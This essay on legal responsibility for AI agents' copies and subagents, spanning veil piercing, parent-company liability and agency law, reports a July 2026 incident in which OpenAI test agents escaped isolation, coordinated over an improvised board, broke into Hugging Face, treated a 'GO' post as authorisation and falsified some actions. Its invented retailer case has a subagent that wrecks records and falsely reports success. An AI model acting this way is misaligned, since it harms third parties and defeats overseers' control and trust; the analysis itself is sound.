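# Who answers for the copies and subagents that AI agents create

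## What happens when an AI agent creates copies or subagents, and why does it blur responsibility?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and place orders. When a job is too big for one process, an agent can start copies of itself or smaller helper agents, divide the work among them and combine the results. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes this practice as becoming common and gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a commercial model whose developer advertises that it can direct up to 100 helpers on a complex task.

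The law already has rules for delegation. Employers answer for their employees, shareholders mostly do not answer for the companies they own, and courts know how to identify who committed an act. But those rules developed around delegates who took some effort to appoint and who usually still existed when somebody filed a claim. An AI agent can create a dozen copies or subagents in a second and delete them within the hour.

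### From one request to seventeen agents

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The file does nothing until a computer runs it. Each running process is called an instance, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. A company turns an instance into an agent by adding instructions, a working memory, tools such as a web browser, and the passwords it needs for the job.

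A copy is another instance of the same model, started by an agent, that can act on its own. "Subagent" is a broader term for any agent that another agent creates or engages to do part of its task, including one that runs on a different model or belongs to a different firm. The agent that divides the task and directs the others is the orchestrator. Starting a subagent takes little more than a message. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes the normal process for its own models, in which a model decides to launch a small number of subagents and exchanges information with them through a collaboration tool.

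In a hypothetical case, a buyer at a retailer types a request to restock the kitchenware range for winter, within a budget. The retailer's purchasing agent runs on a model licensed from a developer and on computers rented from a cloud company. It splits the request into twelve product lines and starts a copy of itself for each. Each copy gets a written brief, a spending limit and the retailer's login for its suppliers' ordering systems. The purchasing agent also engages three agents that other firms run to handle freight, customs forms and credit checks. It takes all these steps without further input from anyone at the retailer.

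The copy in charge of saucepans finds that a supplier's stock list does not match its catalogue. It starts a subagent on a smaller, cheaper model to reconcile the two, and passes on the login. The subagent overwrites records in the supplier's ordering system, the system fails, and the supplier cannot ship anything for several days, at a loss of $2 million. Meanwhile, the subagent reports that the lists now match, and its process ends. The copy includes that in its own report and ends too. Within the hour the other eleven copies have finished, and the buyer is reading a summary of a completed order.

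Authority here passes from the retailer to the purchasing agent, then to a copy, then to a subagent, and this sequence is called a delegation chain. The purchasing agent and everything whose authority traces back to it form an agent group, which here has seventeen members. That count depends on how "agent" is defined. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI agent" both for an agent that another agent has created, including a copy, and for a system of several agents acting together. Under that usage, the retailer's group counts as both seventeen agents and a single agent.

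### Who might answer for the $2 million

The user is the buyer who typed the request. The retailer is the deployer, because it put the agent to work, and also the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. The developer built the model, and the host is the cloud company whose computers ran it. The cheaper model may have a different developer. Each of the three outside firms is also a deployer, perhaps with a different developer and host.

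None of the agents can owe the money, because an AI agent is not a legal person. A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, such as a human or a company. The supplier therefore has to find a human or a company and a reason why they should pay.

The most familiar reason is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms another. The supplier might argue that a careful retailer would have given its copies a login that could read records but not change them. Under strict liability the supplier would not need to show this, because the defendant pays for harm from certain activities or products however careful it was. Blycha and colleagues call it "a live legal question" whether the party responsible for an orchestrator should be strictly liable for the whole swarm. Under vicarious liability, a party is liable for someone else's wrong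 because of its relation to the wrongdoer, even if it was not at fault itself. For example, a haulage company pays when its employed driver hits a parked car.

A supplier that wins in court may also be unable to collect the full damages. Limited liability means that a company's owners lose at most what they invested when the company cannot pay. Suppose the freight agent had caused the loss, and the firm running it had $40,000 in the bank and no insurance. That firm would be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. The supplier would recover at most $40,000 and could not claim the owner's house.

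### Who pays, which agent acted, and who may stop the rest

When a delivery van hits a wall, answering one of these questions usually helps answer the others. The van has one driver, the driver has an employer, and somebody can take away the keys. When an AI agent creates copies or subagents, a good answer to one question may not help with the others.

It is hard to decide who should pay because the chain is long. The buyer asked for saucepans. The retailer set a budget, the developer supplied a model that thousands of other customers use without incident, and the copy instructed the subagent to reconcile two lists. Nobody gave permission to overwrite the supplier's records, but the login allowed it. Today's technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that some system authorised it to act. According to Blycha and colleagues, the protocols cannot establish who is legally responsible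 for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority, a shortfall they call the legal attribution gap.

The ease of making copies makes the problem worse. To hire twelve human buyers, the retailer would have to interview them, sign contracts and find a manager to supervise them. Setting up twelve subsidiaries would require filings and fees. The purchasing agent created twelve copies with one instruction, which it issued by itself. The copies use computing power, which raises the host's bill, but a monthly bill doesn't ensure that anyone has decided to take the risk.

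Finding the agent that acted is harder still. The supplier's log shows only the retailer's account doing many things at once. The copies started out identical except for their briefs, and the subagent no longer exists. Its instructions are lost too, unless someone recorded them. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which draw on other companies' agents and a cluster of cheap helpers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the cheap helpers are long gone, and nobody will claim the build number that the agent used to identify itself when it approved the routing.

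The supplier needs to know which of the seventeen did it because the outside agents lead to other firms, and until someone rules them out, it does not know whom to sue. If every suspect led back to the retailer, the supplier might not need to know. Arbel and colleagues call tying an action to a human principal "thin" identity, and telling one AI agent with stable goals from another "thick" identity. Knowing which one did it also matters for repairs, because a badly written brief affects one copy, whereas a flaw in the weights is present in all of them.

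Stopping the other copies would also have been difficult. Even if the supplier had noticed the damage within minutes, eleven other copies would still have been working under the same login. The supplier could have locked the retailer's account but could not have ended any of the processes. The retailer could have ended its own copies if it had a list of them, but not the freight firm's agent. The host could have cut the power without knowing what else it was shutting down, and the developer could have withdrawn the model from all its customers. The copies need to be stopped within minutes, so a court that later decides who pays can't help with this.

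### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The retailer example is invented, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents did real damage. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents in the test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California's complaint alleges that the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

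According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and reached production credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or applications. The agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that they had also got into four accounts on four other companies' services.

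That statement of 21 July called the affair "an unprecedented cyber incident". Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, could not explain how 700 agents came to act together. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and could see a swarm working from many short-lived environments, but it did not know which model was behind the swarm or who had started it. OpenAI's August publications explain this, at least in outline. The agents began as separate test runs that OpenAI meant to keep isolated, but they found each other through an improvised message board and divided the work, with some hunting for credentials and others handling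 coordination. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which its models learned to collaborate through the official tool. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the specific prompt the agents received.

The numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by outside investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal research model. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents,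 nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to that coordinator.

No parent agent had created the 700 agents, yet they delegated to one another, passing around authority that OpenAI had not given them. OpenAI recounts an episode in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and carried on. Other copies of the same model read the board, judged the activity unethical and left it alone, so an investigator could not have determined whether an agent took part from knowing which weights it ran on.

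Identifying the company behind the agents took about a week, though it should have been easier than in the retailer's case because OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. A security alert on 19 July set off an internal investigation. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings, and the traces matched.

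All the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified had already stopped running by the morning of 12 July. The investigators could reconstruct events only because OpenAI had kept and shared about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They needed their own AI agents to read so much material, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days. They warn that those agents made mistakes they may not have caught. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents under test had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. A supplier that found its ordering system broken and a stranger's login in its logs would have far less evidence.

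Stopping the agents was slow as well, even with one company in charge of all of them. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the July alert, the company halted the test runs and then blocked the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload on that family of models was shut down. They then found another version from the same family still running, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

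## When does a parent company answer for its subsidiary?

A parent company owns the shares of its subsidiary, which can have subsidiaries of its own. If a subsidiary harms somebody and can't pay, the victim will look to the parent for the money. In English and American law, the parent ordinarily isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts. To make the parent pay, the victim has to persuade a court to disregard the subsidiary's separate existence, prove that the parent was itself at fault, or find a law that treats the whole group as one business.

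### Why the parent usually owes nothing

The rule comes from a case about a family boot business in east London, which Aron Salomon sold to a new company in 1892. The Companies Act 1862 required seven shareholders, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each, and Salomon then took another 20,000. He accepted £10,000 of the price as debentures, which here were loans to the company that had to be repaid before its ordinary debts. The company failed after strikes and a slump. Repaying a lender who had advanced money on the debentures would leave about £1,055. Salomon claimed this as the debentures' owner, which left nothing for the ordinary creditors, who claimed £7,733.

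In *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), the liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name, so Salomon should pay its debts. Two lower courts agreed, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed them. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company existed in law, the business belonged to it, regardless of why Salomon had set it up or how many of the shares he held.

Lord Herschell added that creditors could look up who held the shares, and that "no one need trust a limited liability company unless he so please". That is a fair answer to a leather merchant who sold to Salomon's company on credit, but a passer-by run over by the company's cart never chose to deal with it. Much of the later argument about parents and subsidiaries concerns people like the passer-by.

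*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) is the best-known economic defence of limited liability. It argues that without this protection, someone who bought $100 of shares could lose a house. Shareholders would have to watch the managers and each other closely, because each solvent shareholder might have to pay more of a court judgment if the others were poor. The same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so shares would have no single market price reflecting what investors know about the company. Takeovers, which give managers a reason to perform well, would become harder. Investors would put their money into a few companies instead of spreading it over many, and managers would turn down risky projects that were worth doing.

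Few of these benefits depend on protecting a parent. A wholly owned subsidiary has one shareholder, and its shares aren't publicly traded. Easterbrook and Fischel write that letting creditors reach a parent's assets "does not create unlimited liability for any people". They also think parents are more tempted to take excessive risks. A parent can put a little money into a subsidiary, use it for dangerous work and keep the profits if all goes well. If it goes badly, the subsidiary declares bankruptcy and the parent starts another with the same managers.

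Banks and suppliers can protect themselves against this by charging more or by demanding a guarantee from the parent. The victim of a tort, a civil wrong such as negligent driving, usually has no chance to negotiate beforehand. Insurance partly protects victims, since managers who would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy have a reason to buy more cover than the company's own assets would justify. But a subsidiary's managers often work for the parent too and would keep those jobs, so they have less reason to buy the extra cover.

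Even so, Easterbrook and Fischel oppose making parents pay in every case. In their example, the owner of a taxi fleet puts each cab in its own company, and courts routinely combine the companies' assets after an accident. An independent operator with one cab would then have lower costs than the fleet, because only the independent could limit its liability. Business would shift towards small operators, which tend to carry less insurance, and pedestrians would be no better off. Easterbrook and Fischel would therefore have courts step in only when the group's structure has created more risk than separate firms would have.

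### Piercing the veil in American courts

The facts of *Walkovszky v Carlton* (New York Court of Appeals, 1966) resembled that example. A taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. According to his complaint, William Carlton was a shareholder in ten companies, each with two cabs and only the legally required minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The companies allegedly shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garage. Walkovszky sued the driver, all ten companies and Carlton personally.

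The court dismissed the claim against Carlton by five votes to two. Judge Fuld explained that Walkovszky could be arguing either that the ten companies were fragments of one larger business, which would then have to pay, or that Carlton was running the cabs as his own and moving personal money in and out of the companies as it suited him, in which case he would be personally liable. The complaint gave facts to support only the first argument. Thin capital and minimum insurance did not make Carlton liable, because thousands of drivers had lawfully incorporated a single cab with the same policy. Fuld wrote that the legislature should change the $10,000 minimum if it was too little to protect the public.

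Fuld contrasted the case with an earlier one, *Mangan v. Terminal Transportation System*, in which the cab belonged to one of four affiliated companies. Terminal's name was on every taxi, and Terminal inspected, repaired and dispatched them. Terminal owned no shares in the four companies, but the court made it pay because the companies were simply a means of carrying on Terminal's business.

Judge Keating dissented. He argued that Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of capital and taken out their income to avoid claims that were bound to arise from running cabs around the clock. He thought the legislature had set a minimum for owners who could afford no more, and had not meant to shield people whose profits would have paid for better cover. Keating would have held a participating shareholder liable where the company's capital could not meet liabilities "certain to arise in the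 ordinary course of the corporation's business". He relied on *Minton v. Cavaney*, in which a girl had drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool had never had any substantial assets, and California's highest court treated an organiser and director of the company as personally answerable.

Fuld compared the fleet with a lone owner-driver, whose victim would have had the same $10,000 policy to claim against. Keating instead compared it with a single company that owned all twenty cabs, which would have had more assets to lose and more reason to insure them. Keating's approach is better for victims, but it requires judges to decide after an accident how much capital would have been enough.

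Carlton could still be held liable, because the court allowed Walkovszky to redraft the complaint. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968), a lower appeal court let the new version stand. One judge dissented, saying the complaint still gave no facts showing that Carlton was doing business on his own account.

American judges have since built up long lists of factors that count towards piercing. The usual ones are too little capital, neglected formalities such as meetings and records, and offices, staff or bank accounts shared with the owner. Judges also look for an owner who dominates the company or treats its money as personal funds, and for statements that misled creditors about who would pay. McPherson and Raja (2010) note that courts in the same state may weigh different factors. Many judgments end by labelling the subsidiary an "alter ego" or a "mere instrumentality", which gives the next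 claimant little idea of what to prove. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that the whole problem was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor".

### Concealment and evasion in English law

In a divorce case, *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), the UK Supreme Court tried to clear away the metaphors. Michael Prest, an oil trader, owned and controlled a group of companies. The trial judge put his wealth at £37.5 million and ordered him to pay his former wife, Yasmin Prest, £17.5 million. He paid almost none of it. Two of his companies held legal title to seven London properties, and she asked the court to make the companies hand them over.

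Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, thought that talk of shams and façades had confused concealment with evasion. In concealment, someone uses a company to hide who is really acting or who really owns something. A court can uncover the truth without disregarding the company's separate existence. Evasion is narrower, and requires that a person already under a legal obligation deliberately defeats it by putting a company in the way.

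*Jones v Lipman* (1962) is an example of evasion. Lipman agreed to sell a property for £5,250, changed his mind, and transferred it to a company he had bought off the shelf. The judge ordered both Lipman and the company to transfer the property to the buyers. Lipman was already obliged to sell to them before the company became involved, and the company's only purpose was to stop them from enforcing the sale.

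Michael Prest had not done this. His companies had held the properties since long before the marriage broke up, and the trial judge found that his purpose was "wealth protection and the avoidance of tax". Yasmin Prest won on a different ground. He and his companies had refused to disclose how they paid for the properties, and the court inferred that the money was his. The companies therefore held the properties on trust for him, so a court could treat them as his and order their transfer to her.

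Lord Sumption's test rarely helps people harmed by a subsidiary, because a parent that puts a dangerous business into a new company before anyone gets hurt has no existing obligation to evade. He wrote that it is not an abuse to cause a company to incur a liability "in the first place", or to rely on the liability being the company's alone.

The Court of Appeal had already reached a similar conclusion in *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990). People with asbestos-related illness had won a judgment in Texas against Cape, the English parent of an asbestos mining group, and wanted to enforce it in England. They argued that Cape had been present in the United States through its subsidiary because the group operated as a single economic unit. The court refused to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status "merely because it considers that justice so requires".

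Some of the judges in *Prest* doubted whether even this narrow power existed. Lord Neuberger could not find one English case in which a court had pierced the veil properly and successfully. He was tempted to abolish the doctrine, but accepted Lord Sumption's version of it. Lady Hale, with Lord Wilson's agreement, was not sure that every case would fit into concealment or evasion. Lord Mance would not rule out other situations, but expected them to be "novel and very rare".

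### How often American courts pierce

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, made the first large count of veil-piercing cases, using 1,583 American decisions up to 1985 from a legal database. Courts pierced the veil in 636 of them, or 40%, but in none of the nine involving companies with publicly traded shares. They pierced it in 43% of cases against individual shareholders but only 37% of those against parent companies. Claimants won 42% of contract cases and 31% of tort cases.

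Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil more often for contract creditors than for tort victims, and more often to reach individuals than parent companies. Easterbrook and Fischel had written the opposite on both points. Contract disputes more often involve a misleading statement, and courts pierced in almost every case where they found one, but the gap between contract and tort remained after Thompson removed those cases. The gap between individuals and parents came largely from companies with one, two or three shareholders. When more than three individuals owned a private company, courts pierced in 35% of cases, slightly less often than they did for corporate owners.

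Thompson could count only reported decisions, so the 40% figure is not the chance that a given claimant will succeed. Most disputes settle or never reach a court. A parent with an obviously weak defence has good reason to settle early, which takes the claimants' best cases out of the sample.

*Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010), a later count of cases, found that claims succeed more often in tort than in contract, as Easterbrook and Fischel had supposed but contrary to Thompson's finding. It confirmed Thompson's also surprising finding that individual shareholders are at greater risk than corporate groups. Fraud claims succeeded most often. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) examined thirty years of cases to see whether the Great Recession had changed how courts handle piercing, and found that little seemed to have changed.

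Easterbrook and Fischel also compared piercing to lightning, because it seemed "rare, severe, and unprincipled". *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz, 2025) examined over 300 recent decisions in which the claimant had won. In around three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company. The outcomes are therefore more consistent than the language of the judgments suggests. But the sample left out the claimants who lost. Someone injured by an honest subsidiary that had too little money also couldn't rely on deception or the improper removal of assets.

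### When the parent is itself at fault

Lord Sumption pointed out in *Prest* that a controller may be liable for its own acts even if the court does not pierce the corporate veil. A claimant can therefore accept that the subsidiary is a separate company and sue the parent for what the parent did.

The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, with badly polluted soil and groundwater. A subsidiary of CPC International, a company later renamed Bestfoods, owned the plant from 1965 to 1972. Federal law makes anyone who operated such a facility at the time of the pollution liable for the clean-up. The trial judge held CPC liable because it took an active part in the subsidiary's business, choosing its board and filling its senior posts with CPC officials. The appeal court held that a parent could be liable as an operator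 only if the corporate veil could be pierced.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both views. Justice Souter wrote that the question is whether the parent operated the facility, and a parent can control its subsidiary without doing that. An operator must manage or direct work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules. Monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies are normal for an owner and do not make the parent an operator. Sharing directors with the subsidiary does not make the parent an operator either, because courts presume that someone who sits on both boards is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business.

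The evidence that might still count against CPC concerned G.R.D. Williams, its environmental affairs manager, who had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. Because Williams held no post at the subsidiary, he could only have been acting for the parent. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether his involvement amounted to CPC's operating the plant.

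In England the same approach rests on negligence. David Chandler, the first person to succeed with it against a parent company, worked for a Cape subsidiary at Uxbridge, west of London, between 1959 and 1962. He loaded bricks near an asbestos factory with open sides, and dust blew across the site. In 2007 he learned that he had asbestosis. By then the subsidiary no longer existed, and no insurance policy covered the claim, so he sued the parent.

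The Court of Appeal held in *Chandler v Cape* (2012) that the parent had owed Chandler a duty of care. Lady Justice Arden described circumstances in which a parent may owe such a duty to its subsidiary's employees:

- The two companies are in the same business in the relevant respect.
- The parent knows more, or ought to know more, about health and safety in that industry.
- The parent knows, or ought to know, that the subsidiary's way of working is unsafe.
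- The parent ought to foresee that the subsidiary or its employees will rely on it to use its knowledge to protect them.

Cape met all four. It employed medical and scientific staff who dealt with asbestos risks across the group, and it knew about the dust at Uxbridge. Arden rejected any suggestion that the court was piercing the corporate veil. Cape could therefore lose to Chandler even though it had defeated the American claimants in 1990, who had tried to treat the group as one company.

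*Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019) extended the argument from employees to neighbours. More than 1,800 Zambian villagers said that discharges from a copper mine had poisoned their water and land. The mine belonged to a Zambian subsidiary of Vedanta, a British company. To sue in England, the villagers had to show a real case against the parent. The UK Supreme Court held that they had done so, and that no special test applies to parents. A parent owes a duty under the ordinary law of negligence if it has involved itself enough in the harmful activity, for instance by taking it over, supervising it or advising on it. Owning the subsidiary allows the parent to do these things but does not oblige it to.

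Lord Briggs also thought that a parent may owe a duty to the people its subsidiaries affect if it publicly claims to supervise those subsidiaries, even if it does not. The parent's fault in that case is its failure to supervise. Vedanta had published material claiming responsibility for setting environmental standards across the group and for enforcing them through training and monitoring.

In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that more than 40,000 people from the Niger Delta had an arguable case against Shell's British parent company over oil spills from pipelines that its Nigerian subsidiary operated. The Court of Appeal had stopped the case, partly because it thought that a parent takes on no duty merely by issuing compulsory policies to its whole group. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the policies might contain errors that cause harm, or the parent might take active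 steps to see that subsidiaries follow them. Internal documents also suggested that Shell ran its operations by line of business rather than by company.

Neither decision required a parent to pay. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and the Okpabi claimants spent more than five years establishing only that a court should hear their case. Much of the evidence in such cases is in the parent's files, and claimants may not see it until late.

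A parent can also reduce its risk of liability by doing less. Under *Bestfoods* it can keep its own staff away from the plant, and under *Vedanta* it can stay out of safety decisions and stop making promises about them. This may leave the subsidiary's neighbours worse off if the parent has the better engineers. Arden's reference to what a parent ought to know limits this strategy a little, but a parent still owes a duty only if it has done or undertaken something.

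### Treating the group as one business

EU competition law makes it harder for a parent company to avoid liability for its subsidiary. The EU treaties prohibit cartels between "undertakings", and the EU's Court of Justice reads that word to mean an economic unit, which may consist of several companies. The single-unit argument that failed in *Adams v Cape* succeeds here because of the wording of the law. In *Prest*, Lord Sumption mentioned competition rules as an example of a specific legal exception, separate from piercing the veil.

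*Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009) concerned companies in the Dutch Akzo Nobel group that had joined a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The European Commission fined the parent, Akzo Nobel NV, and four subsidiaries a total of €20.99 million, and each was liable for the whole sum. The parent objected that the Commission had not shown that Akzo Nobel NV played any part in the cartel.

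The Court of Justice upheld the fine. A parent is responsible when its subsidiary does not decide its own conduct on the market but follows the parent's instructions in all material respects. If the parent owns all the shares, the court presumes that it exercised this decisive influence. The Commission then only has to prove ownership, and the parent must produce evidence that the subsidiary acted independently, which parents seldom manage to do. Influence over the subsidiary's general commercial policy is enough, so a parent cannot escape responsibility by proving that it did not know about the cartel.

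*Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021) extended liability from parent to subsidiary. The Commission had fined the German manufacturer Daimler for its part in a cartel of truck makers. Sumal, a Spanish company that had bought two Mercedes trucks, sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary for the about €22,000 it said it had overpaid, although the Commission's decision had not named that subsidiary.

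The Court of Justice held that a victim may choose to sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement, but must prove that the companies form one economic unit and that the subsidiary's business has a specific link with the infringement. Selling the products that the cartel covered would be such a link. A subsidiary in the same group that makes something unrelated would not have to pay. The subsidiary can dispute both points, as well as the infringement itself unless the Commission has already established it in a decision.

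The presumption solves an evidence problem that defeats many other claimants, because a share register is easier to obtain than minutes of what a parent told its managers. But it may also make a parent liable for misconduct it tried to prevent. This is easier to justify for cartels, where the whole group may profit from higher prices, than for every accident at a subsidiary.

### Making shareholders pay in proportion

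Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a much broader change in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). When a company cannot pay its tort victims, its shareholders would pay the rest in proportion to their holdings. Limited liability would still protect them against lenders and suppliers, who can negotiate their terms.

Suppose a company owes $10 million to people it has injured and has only $4 million. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, the shareholders would owe the remaining $6 million in proportion to their shares. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe $60,000, even if every other shareholder were bankrupt. Shareholders would therefore have no reason to investigate each other's wealth, which answers one of Easterbrook and Fischel's main objections to unlimited liability. To stop investors from avoiding liability by selling as soon as trouble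 appeared, the proposal would hold liable those who owned the shares when victims first sued or when managers first realised that claims were very likely, whichever came first.

California had a version of this rule for all company debts, including contract debts, until 1931. Thompson suggests this history may help explain why California courts pierced the veil more often than the national average, but adds that nobody knows how often creditors used the rule. California's experience therefore shows that companies can exist under proportional liability, but not how well victims would be compensated.

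Joseph Grundfest made the main reply in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), arguing that capital markets would defeat the rule. Investors whose assets a court could seize would sell their shares in dangerous companies to investors whom courts could not easily reach, such as foreign funds, or to shell companies with little else to lose. The sellers could still bet on the share price through other financial contracts, while victims would be left with shareholders who could not pay. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that such arrangements would be costly and incomplete, so the rule would still make companies more careful.

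Grundfest's reply is strongest for companies with thousands of shareholders and weaker for a wholly owned subsidiary of a solvent parent. In that case, the parent's proportional share is 100%, the victim knows whom to sue, and the parent cannot sell its stake unnoticed on a stock exchange. The proposal also weakens the taxi argument. An independent driver who incorporated a single cab would lose protection against tort claims too, so breaking up the fleet would give small operators no legal advantage. Small operators would still have fewer assets to pay a victim, which is a reason to combine the rule with compulsory insurance.

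### What a claimant has to prove

| Basis of the claim | What the claimant must prove | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing, United States | Control by the owner, plus abuse such as deception or draining assets; in some states, an active role and far too little capital | Ownership alone, or minimum insurance alone (*Walkovszky*) |
| Veil piercing, England | An existing obligation that the parent deliberately evaded by putting a company in the way (*Prest*) | Injustice to the victim, or a group run as a single unit |
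| Parent as operator, US pollution law | The parent itself ran the part of the facility's work that relates to pollution (*Bestfoods*) | Shared directors, budget control or general policies |
| Parent's negligence, England | The parent took over, supervised or advised on the harmful activity, or said publicly that it supervised it, and its carelessness caused the harm (*Chandler*, *Vedanta*, *Okpabi*) | The power to intervene, if the parent never used it or claimed to use it |
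| EU competition law, parent | An infringement by the subsidiary and ownership of all its shares; the parent must then disprove its influence (*Akzo Nobel*) | A partial shareholding without evidence of influence |
| EU competition law, subsidiary | One economic unit, and a link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement (*Sumal*) | Membership of the same group |
| Proportional liability (proposal only) | A tort debt that the company cannot pay, and the size of each shareholding | A contract debt |

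## Who is liable today when a delegated agent causes harm?

The retailer in the kitchenware example gave its purchasing agent a job but owns no shares in it, so the rules on parents and subsidiaries don't apply directly. When one person does a job for another, courts turn first to agency law. It determines when a legal agent, meaning someone who acts for a principal, can commit the principal to a contract, and when the principal is liable for harm the legal agent causes.

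### If the buyers had been human

Suppose the retailer had used a purchasing manager, twelve buyers and a temporary clerk, and the clerk had overwritten the supplier's records. American judges would probably consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). This influential summary of the law comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers.

Legal agents have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. An instruction to restock within a budget covers comparing stock lists and placing orders, but hardly covers altering another company's records. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's conduct. A retailer that gives its buyers a login to the ordering system leads suppliers to think the buyers may place orders. An order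 would then bind the retailer even if it had privately told the buyer not to place it.

Authority mostly matters for contracts. For accidents, the supplier would base its claim on the clerk's employment. An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which includes doing assigned work badly. If a clerk carelessly corrupts records while reconciling two lists, the retailer pays even if its managers did nothing wrong. Using the login to steal from the supplier for personal gain would probably fall outside the scope of the clerk's employment.

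The retailer may also be at fault itself, for example by choosing an unsuitable clerk or failing to train or supervise them. The supplier would then need to prove that the retailer's own carelessness caused the loss.

The freight, customs and credit firms would be independent contractors. A company ordinarily isn't liable for the negligence of an outside firm it hires if it doesn't control how that firm works. The main exceptions are careless selection of the contractor, unusually dangerous work, and duties that the law doesn't let the company pass on.

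### Who answers for a legal subagent

In agency law, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do what the agent has agreed to do for a principal. The appointing agent is "responsible to the principal" for the subagent's conduct, according to section 3.15 of the Restatement, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*.

Suppose the retailer had hired a buying agency, and the agency had hired a freelancer to reconcile the lists. If the freelancer overwrote the records, the retailer would face the same consequences as if the agency had done it. The retailer could claim against the agency it hired, and the agency against the freelancer it hired, so the agency would have a reason to choose its freelancers carefully.

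Because the principal doesn't choose the subagent, the law restricts when an agent can appoint one. As Kolt explains, a legal agent can typically do so in only two situations. The first is when the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. The second is an emergency or other unforeseen event in which the agent can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests.

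The rule doesn't make agents responsible for everyone they recruit. A shop manager who hires an assistant on the shop's behalf has appointed a coagent. Both work for the shop, and the manager is not automatically responsible for the assistant's conduct.

The condition about consent is awkward to apply when the purchasing agent replaces the buying agency, because Kolt notes that it is difficult and controversial to determine what an AI agent "believes". The retailer could avoid much of this difficulty by stating in advance whether the purchasing agent may start copies, use other models or hire outside firms.

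The retailer can't secure a right to recover its losses in the same way, because the purchasing agent isn't a legal person and can't be sued as the agency could. Its only recourse is its contract with the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, complains that developers routinely use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller providers and deployers. The retailer may therefore bear a cost that a chain of human firms would have passed back to whoever made the mistake.

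The outcome would differ if the retailer had rented the whole purchasing service from a vendor that ran the agent. The vendor is a company, so it could legally be the appointing agent, and the retailer could sue it for what the copies and subagents did. Section 3.15 fails only where a link in the delegation chain has no legal person behind it other than the principal.

### Whether an AI agent is a legal agent or a tool

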